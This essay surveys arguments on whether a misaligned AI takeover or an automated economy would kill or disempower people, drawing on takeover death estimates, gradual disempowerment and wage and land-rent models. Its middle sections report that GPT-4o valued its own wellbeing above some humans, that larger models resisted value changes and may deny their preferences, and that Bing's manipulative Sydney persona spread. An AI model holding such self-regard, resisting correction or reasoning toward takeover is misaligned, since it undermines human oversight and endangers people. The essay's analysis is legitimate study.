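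Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument I find stronger in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website. They argue that a little concern for humans would probably be the wrong kind. Suppose a machine wants "free people getting what they want" and sets aside a billionth of the universe for it. It might grant every wish, including the first one anybody makes for everyone to die. It might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them, because they far outnumber us. It might also "improve" the humans it keeps. Conservationists care about nature, but many would get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive if they could. A machine with a similar attitude to humanity might remove things that we regard as essential to us.

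Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound harder than it is. When people try to help a creature and it plainly hates the help, they usually try something else. A machine wouldn't need a complete theory of human good to see that people don't want to be killed, or to leave them alone if it was unsure how to help. After this exchange, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned superintelligence might warp existing people rather than kill them, though he still doubted that it would treat them well by their own standards.

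A machine might also spare people if it expected to benefit. It could meet aliens willing to trade for surviving humans, or suspect that it was in a simulation designed to test how it treated them. Even a small chance could be enough. If the machine saw one chance in a million of a reward worth a thousandth of its resources, the expected gain would be a billionth of its resources, several times what it would lose from a year's delay. But at such long odds, it could imagine rewards for many other kinds of behaviour. Soares asks why anyone would trade for humans rather than for giant gold obelisks. I wouldn't put much weight on this reason in either direction.

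### How many people would die?

Greenblatt has tried to quantify these arguments in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half the people alive at the time to die, which today would be four billion, and puts the chance of complete extinction at about 25 per cent. He counts people as dead if an AI alters them beyond recognition without their consent, but not if they agree to become digital copies.

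He first considers industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and 20 per cent likely that a small motive would fail to save them. It could fail because the AIs were impatient, were locked in an industrial race, or never got round to such a minor task. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs that care much more, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

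The takeover itself could also be deadly. If expansion doesn't wipe people out, he expects the struggle for power to kill a quarter of them on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because the AIs want people dead or changed. The three extinction figures combine to about 23 per cent, which he rounds up.

The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85 per cent chance that AIs would care at least a little. One reader who accepted the general shape of the argument said he could not go above 10 or 15 per cent, and put most of that on trade with aliens. If we use his number and keep Greenblatt's 20 per cent chance of failure, the chance that a small motive saves people from expansion falls from about 70 per cent to about 10. Neither man has much evidence for his figure. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that the forecast depends on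 how likely slight concern is, and that billions of people die even in the optimistic version.

### Survival without power

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on AI risk, thinks the most likely outcome on the present course is somewhere between extinction and a good future. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he predicts that humanity will survive, perhaps in great comfort, but will never control more than a tiny share of the universe's resources.

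Nesov compares people with the animals that humans treat worst. Farm animals suffer because somebody profits from a process that hurts them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have nothing to gain by treating them badly. Wild species die out when they are expensive or awkward to protect, but a secure superintelligence could protect people with very little of its resources. It would need only about as much concern for them as humans might feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which humans probably wouldn't allow to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. Nesov thinks training on human writing could plausibly produce that much concern, and that competent AIs would take care not to lose it later.

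People in this future could have excellent medicine and every freedom that fits within their allowance of matter and computing power, but they could never become the equals of the minds in charge. In the very distant future, as the universe's resources ran down, their small share would also limit how long they could survive. This future is gentler than the one in the passage Joy quoted, where humans are livestock, because the machines need not run anyone's life, but it would still be a sacrifice in the broad sense.

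One objection is that survival without real power seems to require the machines to value people within a narrow range. If they valued people slightly less, people would die, and if they valued them somewhat more, people would get a real share of power. Nesov can answer that the range is wide, because keeping people alive takes so few resources and giving them a real share of power takes so many. He would have more trouble explaining why the machines would spare the people who are alive at the time. He admits that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. In his terms the future of humanity would survive, even though eight billion people had died to save a little time.

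### Do present models value human lives?

Everyone in this dispute is guessing about the values of machines that don't exist yet. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the values of existing ones. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question in both orders to cancel out any habit of choosing the first option.

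They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², choosing the values that best fitted the answers. To predict a choice between x and y, their model divides the gap between the two averages by their combined spread:

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability that x beats y is then Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give a probability of one half, and a gap equal to the square root gives 84 per cent. Larger models fitted this pattern better. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples showed circular preferences, where a model prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

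To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's utilities:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

N is the number of lives from country X, a measures how much that number matters, and b sets the starting level. The point where two countries' curves give equal utility is the exchange rate between their lives. By this measure, the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o equated one Japanese life with about ten American lives. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. In a separate comparison, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

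The formula can produce a ratio of ten to one in more than one way. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. A strong preference for Japanese lives gives a large ratio, but so does a slight preference when a is small, meaning that the number of lives has little effect on the model's answers. The models also could not answer that two outcomes were equally good. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the values language models express in surveys change a good deal with the format of the questions. Fewer circular preferences make it less likely that the answers are noise, but a model that is consistent under one wording can still give different answers under another.

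The study offers some support for both sides. Larger models tended to assign low utility to gaining power by coercion, which fits Christiano's view that training on human writing gives models some decency. But larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, and GPT-4o's apparent concern for people was mixed with partiality and self-regard, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they were choosing between sentences, which is very different from deciding whether to spare humanity.

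The shape of the curve may matter more than the national rankings. On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in lives adds the same utility. Nobody tested GPT-4o with billions of lives, and the curve may not hold that far. If it did, a fall from eight billion people to 800 million would be no worse than one from ten to one. A machine with those values would try hard to save the last few people on Earth, but it might accept billions of deaths to make its takeover a little safer.

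## Could an automated economy price people out without any hostile machine?

An AI could help starve people without having any views about whose lives matter, for example by buying electricity for its owner's warehouse at a price that households couldn't match.

For anyone to die this way, the economy would have to keep growing without serving most people, and those people would have to become too poor to buy what they need.

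### Companies without human customers

In his 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. Alexander then removes these people one at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, software runs the company and an automated investment fund owns it. Finally, he replaces the mother with other automated companies, which use the batteries in lorries that carry raw materials between them, so the battery company keeps growing without benefiting anyone.

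Alexander sees an obvious problem with this story: every chain of sales should end with a person who wants something, because the first companies had to sell to people and the next ones had to sell to those companies. He can imagine an exception in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel, so the two could trade forever. But nobody would have a reason to set up such a loop, so he thinks it would have to form by accident.

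A long chain of companies could also end up serving its customers less. Suppose a hundred companies stand between a mine and the person who buys the final product, and each directs 99 per cent of its effort to what that person wants. If the losses compound, only 37 per cent of the effort would still serve the buyer by the hundredth company. As a real example, Alexander cites a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between London and New York, so that financial traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic.

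He doubts that the future will look like this, mainly because he expects a superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before a whole economy can form around slower machines. The AI researcher Andrew Critch takes the possibility more seriously. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 essay in which he gives a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand control of Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction. This is a personal estimate, not the result of an economic model. He thinks it would most likely happen because automated industries become able to sustain one another without people.

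Alexander was developing an idea from his review of *The Age of Em* (2016), a book by the economist Robin Hanson. The workers in Hanson's economy are "ems", digital minds copied from human brains. Ems want things, so the economy has plenty of customers, but they think too fast for ordinary people to compete with them. They are also easy to copy. If an em earns more than its hardware costs to run, somebody can profit by making another one, so the copying continues until wages barely cover the hardware. An ordinary person could do the same job for the same pay, but that pay may not be enough to live on.

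### Why institutions have looked after people

Governments could tax Alexander's steel company or close it, but Kulveit and colleagues explain why governments might lose interest in doing so. They describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence step by step as economies, states and cultures come to depend less on them. In their view, institutions serve people tolerably well today partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people's work, money and cooperation, and the researchers think we underestimate how much this need protects us, because nobody has seen a society without it.

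In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Somebody can buy a coffee because she has a wage, and farmers and shippers supply the beans because she can pay. If AI did the work, she would lose that wage, and companies would do better by selling to whoever had the money instead. Firms that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Students would also stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, which would give employers even more reason to use machines.

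Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of a booming economy. In the severe one, they can't afford necessities, either because AI-run companies have bid up the price of land and energy or because suppliers have stopped making things for customers with so little money. Even then, some goods might stay cheap, so people could have unlimited entertainment, and drugs that made them feel wonderful, while struggling to pay for food.

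States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Rulers who live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and often listen to them less, and profits from AI could have the same effect. Norway is an exception, though it was already a democracy when it found oil, so countries that have strong institutions before they automate may do better. But police officers and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would not face that risk.

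Cultures have needed people to sustain them. A creed that ruined all its followers would tend to die out with them, which limited how harmful a successful creed could be. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, a creed could flourish after it stopped benefiting its human followers.

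The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it has spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

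These losses can reinforce one another. A company that replaces its workers makes more money, and it can spend some of that money on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes automation more popular. If the government responds by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend on a government that needs very little from them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

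### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the market and public opinion can influence one another for harm as easily as for good, so they may not keep one another in check. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company with a larger share of the economy and better machines for persuading people would have more influence of this kind.

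Other critics say this is nothing new, since rich people and large companies have always bent laws in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even the cruellest governments have needed people to grow food and staff the police, and collapsed if they failed to keep enough of them alive. This reply is persuasive about the long run, but it means that the danger begins only when machines can replace nearly everyone a ruler needs, because a government that still depends on a tenth of its people has a reason to look after that tenth.

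People might also see the problem coming and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country which held back would fall behind its rivals, and that companies would look for ways around costly rules. They discuss taxes on AI income and compulsory human oversight, but expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. These arguments show that restraint would come under pressure, but not that it would fail. Rich countries have banned child labour for generations, although some employers would profit from it. But workers and voters have defended that ban, and they are the people who would be losing influence in an automated economy.

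*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose influence. Chip factories and power stations need investment, long supply chains and a fair amount of social peace, and a country whose people were losing their livelihoods might not provide these for long. But a crisis would only delay the process unless people used the time to change its direction, which hungry people are often poorly placed to do.

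### When wages rise and when they collapse

The argument so far doesn't establish how poor people would become. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages would change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine would need for each. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time.

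The tasks need one another, as a restaurant needs both cooking and washing-up. While machines can do only some of them, people are scarce and earn more than machines that do the same amount of work. They lose this advantage when the automated share of tasks reaches

$$\hat{\Phi}=\frac{K}{K+L}$$

where L is the number of workers and K is the stock of machines, measured by how many workers' tasks they can do. If there are ten machines for every worker, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Beyond it, there are too few human-only tasks to keep everyone busy, so some people do work that machines can also do, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

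Korinek and Suh consider a case with ten machines per worker and tasks that depend strongly on one another. The figures below come from their formula, with output and wages both starting at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 86% | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

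In the model, wages rise almost sevenfold and then fall by about 85 per cent, while output never falls. Wages peak just before they collapse, so high wages would be a poor reason to dismiss the danger. The collapse wipes out all of workers' gains and leaves them with only an eleventh of what the economy produces, but their final wage is no lower than it was before automation.

That example holds the number of machines fixed, but automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, which makes workers scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast tasks are automated compared with how fast machines are built. On Korinek and Suh's figures, if some tasks always remain for people, wages can keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Above that rate, wages fall to the level of a machine's earnings and stay there.

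The simulations vary how quickly machines take over tasks. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise with it. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If machines quickly take over many tasks but a long list of difficult ones remains, wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year.

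Land makes the outlook for wages worse because nobody can build more of it. Korinek and Suh add to their model an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of all income. Even with the slow 1 per cent automation, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Without the fixed input, wages would keep rising forever under slow automation.

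Korinek and Suh also consider reserving some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep rising even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also help workers, though it lowers output. But their basic model has a single household that owns all the machines and does all the work. Whether anyone would go hungry depends on how people without machines would live, which the model leaves out.

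### A wage that never reaches zero

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about workers' total earnings. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that machines can do every job if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. In his model, wages never reach zero, because a person who does a job frees computing power for other uses. An employer would therefore pay a worker up to the price of the computing power needed to replace her.

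Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour. If replacing a worker takes ten chips, an employer will pay her up to $20 an hour. If better software then does her job on a tenth of a chip, the employer will pay her at most 20 cents an hour, or $1.60 for an eight-hour day. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin mention a common comparison of AI and people to people and ants. A human with better things to do might gain from trading with ants, but that doesn't mean the ants would get a good price.

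Restrepo explains why Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage would not reserve certain essential jobs for people, though some readers expect it to. If only people made electrical repairs, for example, and their number stayed the same while machines produced more and more of everything else, the shortage of repairs would hold the economy back. It would then be profitable to have machines do repairs too. In Ricardo's terms, the machines are like a country large enough to make both goods, and its costs set the price at which the small country must sell.

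Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's suggestion that most human work may never be important enough to automate. He means work such as hospitality and live performance, which the economy could grow without. But this would protect these jobs only while people did them for less than a machine would cost, and an actor who asked for more would be worth replacing.

Wages in Restrepo's model therefore level off while the economy keeps growing. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that total computing power might one day reach 10⁵⁴. Even at 10¹⁸ each, eight billion brains would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of that total, and labour's share of income would be about as small.

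A tiny share of a vast economy could still be a good living, and Restrepo argues that it would be. Workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, which would leave them as well off as they were. If they choose to stay in the AGI economy, their total wages there must be at least as high. In the example above, $1.60 might buy a great deal, because machines would have made most goods very cheap.

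The argument works only if computing power and labour are the only scarce things. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone that also needs land or energy has to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of both. He also shows that combined wages and land rents would still rise, but that helps only people who own land or receive a share of the rent.

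### What a fifth of a hectare can earn

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or a fifth of a hectare per person. That much good American land grows a little over two tonnes of maize a year, worth about $370 at $170 a tonne. The US Department of Agriculture put the average rent for cropland in 2024 at $160 an acre, so a tenant would pay about $80 a year for the plot.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have measured how much electricity large American solar farms produce. At the typical yield they found for panels that follow the Sun, the same plot would produce about 195 megawatt-hours a year, worth $7,800 at $40 per megawatt-hour. That averages 22 kilowatts, enough to run about 16 AI chips with their cooling, if batteries or the grid supplied power at night. At $2 an hour each, the chips would bring in about $280,000 a year.

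| Use of a fifth of a hectare | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| Growing maize | $370 |
| Selling solar electricity | $7,800 |
| Renting out chips that run on the electricity | $280,000 |

These figures are revenues rather than profits, and most of the last one would pay for the chips, which might cost half a million dollars to buy and house. But the owner of the chips could pay a hundred times the farm rent and still spend less than 3 per cent of the revenue on land.

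The comparison with wages is starker in energy than in dollars. A human body runs on 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Suppose engineers build a robot that does a day's work on the same energy and costs almost nothing to make. A worker competing with it could earn the price of 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. The plot of land that feeds her could produce about 530 kilowatt-hours a day if it were covered with solar panels. Even if half of that paid for the panels, anyone who wanted to farm the plot would have to offer its owner the equivalent of 265 kilowatt-hours a day, more than a hundred times her wage.

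She could live on much less land by eating mostly maize from very productive fields. But even if she needed only a tenth of the plot, the rent would still be about eleven times her wage. She is priced out even though the robot in this example is no more efficient than she is, because solar panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, many times the share that crops turn into food. Her comparative advantage would still get her a job, but the wage would not cover her food.

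### Why this has not caused hunger

Data centres have left hardly anyone short of food, mainly because they need very little land, although landowners already have some reason to prefer solar panels to maize. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's total. If solar farms on cropland had supplied all of it, they would have covered about 0.03 per cent of the world's cropland. In practice, much of the power came from coal, gas and nuclear plants, and panels can also go on roofs and in deserts. The owner of a data centre could afford to pay a hundred times the farm rent but doesn't have to, because so many landowners would accept far less.

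Demand would have to grow enormously before this changed. In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, which would still need only 0.06 per cent of cropland. To need a tenth of cropland, data centres would have to use about 375 times as much electricity as they did in 2024. Reaching that level would take more than 40 years at the growth rate in the IEA's projection, but less than nine if demand doubled every year, as it might once machines were building machines.

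People would also have to lose their ability to pay for food. If solar panels began to displace crops today, food prices would rise, farmers would earn more by growing food, and most customers in rich countries would pay the higher prices. But the about 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day could not, so they would be in danger long before the average wage fell below what a person needs.

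Car fuel already competes with food for land, as an automated economy might on a larger scale. More than a third of American maize goes to make ethanol, which takes about 12 million hectares, nearly thirty times the area of solar panels that could have powered every data centre in 2024. Part of the crop comes back as animal feed, and Americans haven't starved, because they can afford other food. In Bengal in 1943, many people couldn't, and between two and three million died in the famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the food supply that year was only slightly below normal, but wartime spending had pushed the price of rice far beyond the wages of rural labourers. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen believed, but few doubt that people starved partly because others could pay more.

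### Power bills and water

Competition for electricity is already visible where data centres have grown faster than power supplies. PJM runs the largest electricity grid in the United States, serving more than 65 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds auctions to pay power stations for promising to be available when demand is highest. These payments rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the next. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the later total to existing and planned data centres. That $9.3 billion is about $140 for each resident, though businesses pay part of it.

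Growing demand can hold down electricity bills, because a grid has large fixed costs and new customers can help to pay them. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew faster. Whether demand pushes prices up depends largely on whether suppliers have spare capacity or can build more in time. New power stations could relieve the shortage that PJM's customers are paying for, but building would not relieve a shortage of land.

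Lawrence Berkeley also estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, mostly for cooling. American farmers take about that much for irrigation every three and a half hours. Nationally, data centres therefore compete little with farms for water, though a large one could still strain a dry town's supply, and its neighbours would be right to object.

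Local voters can also secure laws that protect them from being outbid. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator order large new users, including data centres, to disconnect during a power emergency, even though their owners might well pay more than households to stay connected. This protection depends on politicians needing households' votes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that sort of influence.

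Higher bills in New Jersey therefore confirm only part of the mechanism. They show that companies pursuing ordinary profits can make a necessity more expensive for people they have nothing against. People would be priced out if households used less power or ate less year after year because the machines' owners could pay more, even after suppliers had had time to build more capacity.

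## Would ownership or promised payouts protect people?

A worker whose wage no longer covers her food could still eat if she owned shares in the companies that replaced her. Many pensioners already live partly on dividends, and in an economy that had grown a thousandfold, a small portfolio could pay more than she ever earned. People who own nothing would need a tax, a contract or charity to provide the same income. Both groups would still have to bid against machines for land.

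### Ten times richer and unable to rent a field

Suppose world income is 100 units and people receive all of it. Landlords collect 5 units in rent. Growing everyone's food takes a tenth of the land by value, so the rent on that land is half a unit. Owners of natural resources receive roughly 5 per cent of income today, according to the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025).

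Suppose the economy grows 10,000-fold while people's share of its income falls to 0.1 per cent, and the rest goes to companies that machines run for their own purposes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| World income | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| People's share | 100% | 0.1% |
| People's income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rent on the land that feeds them | 0.5 | 5,000 |

People can now buy ten times as many clothes, phones and medicines as before. But if they pooled everything they had, they could rent only a fifth of the land they need for food.

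If h is people's share of world income, n is the share that goes to rent, and f is the fraction of the land people need, they can afford it only if

$$h \ge f\,n$$

In the example, f is a tenth and n is 5 per cent, so people need at least half a per cent of world income, and rent would take all of that. The size of the economy doesn't appear in the formula. Growth lets people buy more manufactured goods, but it doesn't help them rent land unless they keep their share of the growth.

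The example assumes that everyone rents land. A family that owns its field can keep farming it however high rents go, provided the courts still protect its title. People could also get by on less land if they found better ways to produce food. But rent could become a much larger share of income. Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to natural resources to stay low for a long time but to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. If that share reached half, people would need 5 per cent of world income to rent the same land.

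### Who would receive the dividends?

Pooling everyone's income also hides the people who have none. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent hold no stocks. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the public stock held by American households, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. About 50 per cent of that half's wealth is in property, mostly their own homes. Homes offer limited protection against rising land prices, because most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

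Once machines can do all the work, rich families can accumulate more machines without raising anyone's wages. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all wealth to end up with the people who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, particularly those who saved most and invested for the long run. Ordinary savers may also be shut out of the best investments. Small investors can rarely buy shares in private firms, which held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today.

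Trammell and Patel think a steep, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop this, and that it would have to be global. If two countries start with equal capital and one raises its tax, investors can put all their new money in the other. That country would then have twice as much capital as the one that raised its tax after around a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, or within a year if it earns 100 per cent.

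The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labour's share of income falls to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep earning enough to justify more investment, however much already exists. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, new machines must earn 33 per cent every year, forever.

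If he is right, labour's share might level off at 20 or 30 per cent, which would be plenty to pay for land in the example above. But his argument doesn't rule out a much lower level, and he says he has no idea how most of these forces will turn out.

Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying a tax on capital, because savers who can't get the return they want will save less, leaving people with fewer machines to work with and lower wages. This objection is serious while most people still live on wages, but it loses its force once wages are negligible, because the payments the tax would fund would then be worth much more to people than the wages they lost. In a January 2026 addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel described a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, which would avoid discouraging saving but would not stop capital ownership from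 becoming concentrated.

Keeping people alive would take much less redistribution than making them equal. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculated in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. That share is ten times what people need to rent land in the example. But if a government promises $40,000 rather than 5 per cent, and the economy then grows another hundredfold, the payment will shrink to 0.05 per cent of output, a tenth of what people need for the land alone. A promise meant to protect people through rapid growth should therefore be a share of the economy rather than a fixed sum.

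### Would today's owners keep their place?

Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI, worries that owners would probably keep their place too securely. In an essay that Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten, he reasons that everyone will get roughly equally good investment advice from AI, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate. People will no longer be able to rise by working or starting a company, which would keep the current ranking of wealth fixed.

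The AI researcher Beren Millidge predicts nearly the opposite. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, Europe's landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system, yet within two centuries they had become minor figures. They owned farmland when the highest returns came from factories and railways. Buying a little of everything would not have prevented this, because much of the growth came from new firms whose founders started with small loans and reinvested their profits. Landowners also couldn't tell how much a site was worth to a manufacturer, so they charged too little and the manufacturer kept the difference.

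If a little of each round of growth goes to newcomers, the old owners' share keeps shrinking. If they start with the whole economy and lose 1 per cent of their share each round, they will still have half of the economy after 68 rounds. But Millidge thinks today's incumbents probably capture less than half of new value. If owners lost half of their share every round, they would fall below the half per cent in the land example after eight rounds.

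The newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people, however, and humanity lost nothing when a mill owner became richer than a duke. The comparison holds only if AIs can keep what they earn. Millidge therefore wants to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and he sees little direct economic reason for anyone to build them deliberately. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who criticised Trammell and Patel in *Dos Capital*, is less confident. He thinks an economy run by AIs would work badly if they couldn't own anything, and that if they could, they would end up with nearly all the capital.

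Formal ownership might not give people much control. Shareholders already find it hard to supervise managers who know far more about the business than they do, and Millidge expects AI managers to make this much worse. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comparison of human property rights to a claim of ownership written in crayon on an index card and waved at the sea. A misaligned superintelligence might well give a share certificate as little weight as that, but the comparison fits aligned AIs less well, because they could respect property for as long as the people they answer to did.

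Laine's and Millidge's forecasts for the rich contradict each other, but people who own nothing do badly in both. However, Millidge expects most people to live better than they do now, at least for some decades, partly because humans may keep political power longer than economic power.

### What oil has done for citizens

In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine says his larger concern, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, is that societies will have less reason to care about people once AI replaces their labour. He has complained that many readers took his argument to be mainly about inequality between people. He and Luke Drago developed the larger concern in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares governments and companies that rely on AI revenue to oil states whose rulers can neglect their citizens.

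The evidence from oil states is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time, some as far back as 1800, and found that governments did not generally become more authoritarian as resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, oil does most damage to democracy when the money goes straight to the state, as income from AI might if a government owned the systems.

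People under authoritarian rule aren't always poor. Qatar's gas revenue pays for its citizens' free schooling and health care, and many have well-paid state jobs, but they can't vote their ruler out. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but have no comparable claim to the revenue. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made income per head one of the highest in Africa, while much of the population stayed poor.

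Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend to help with a budget shortfall. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the dividend, like other state spending, needs the legislature's approval. Alaskans still receive a dividend, and they can vote out politicians who cut it.

Drago and Laine's comparison probably understates the danger in one way, since even the richest oil state needs people to police its streets and clean its hospitals. But it may also be too pessimistic, because an AI economy could be far richer than any oil state, and its rulers could feed everyone with a much smaller share of their income.

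### What AI companies have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is normally a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. But the charter is a statement of principles, and people can't sue OpenAI simply because they belong to humanity.

The company's original financial structure gave the promise more substance. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the new arm. In October 2025 it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

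Suppose an early investor's $10 million grows a thousandfold, to $10 billion. Under the cap, she would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $9 billion. Under the new structure, she keeps all $10 billion. If her investment grew 50-fold, the nonprofit would have received nothing from it under the cap. The Foundation is therefore better off with shares if OpenAI does moderately well, but the public would have received much more under the cap if OpenAI came to dominate the world economy.

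The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the restructuring after OpenAI agreed to conditions. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The attorneys general can act if OpenAI breaks its commitments, but those commitments don't include a payment to everyone the technology puts out of work.

OpenAI's company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. But those people can't sue to enforce this duty. Only shareholders can, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

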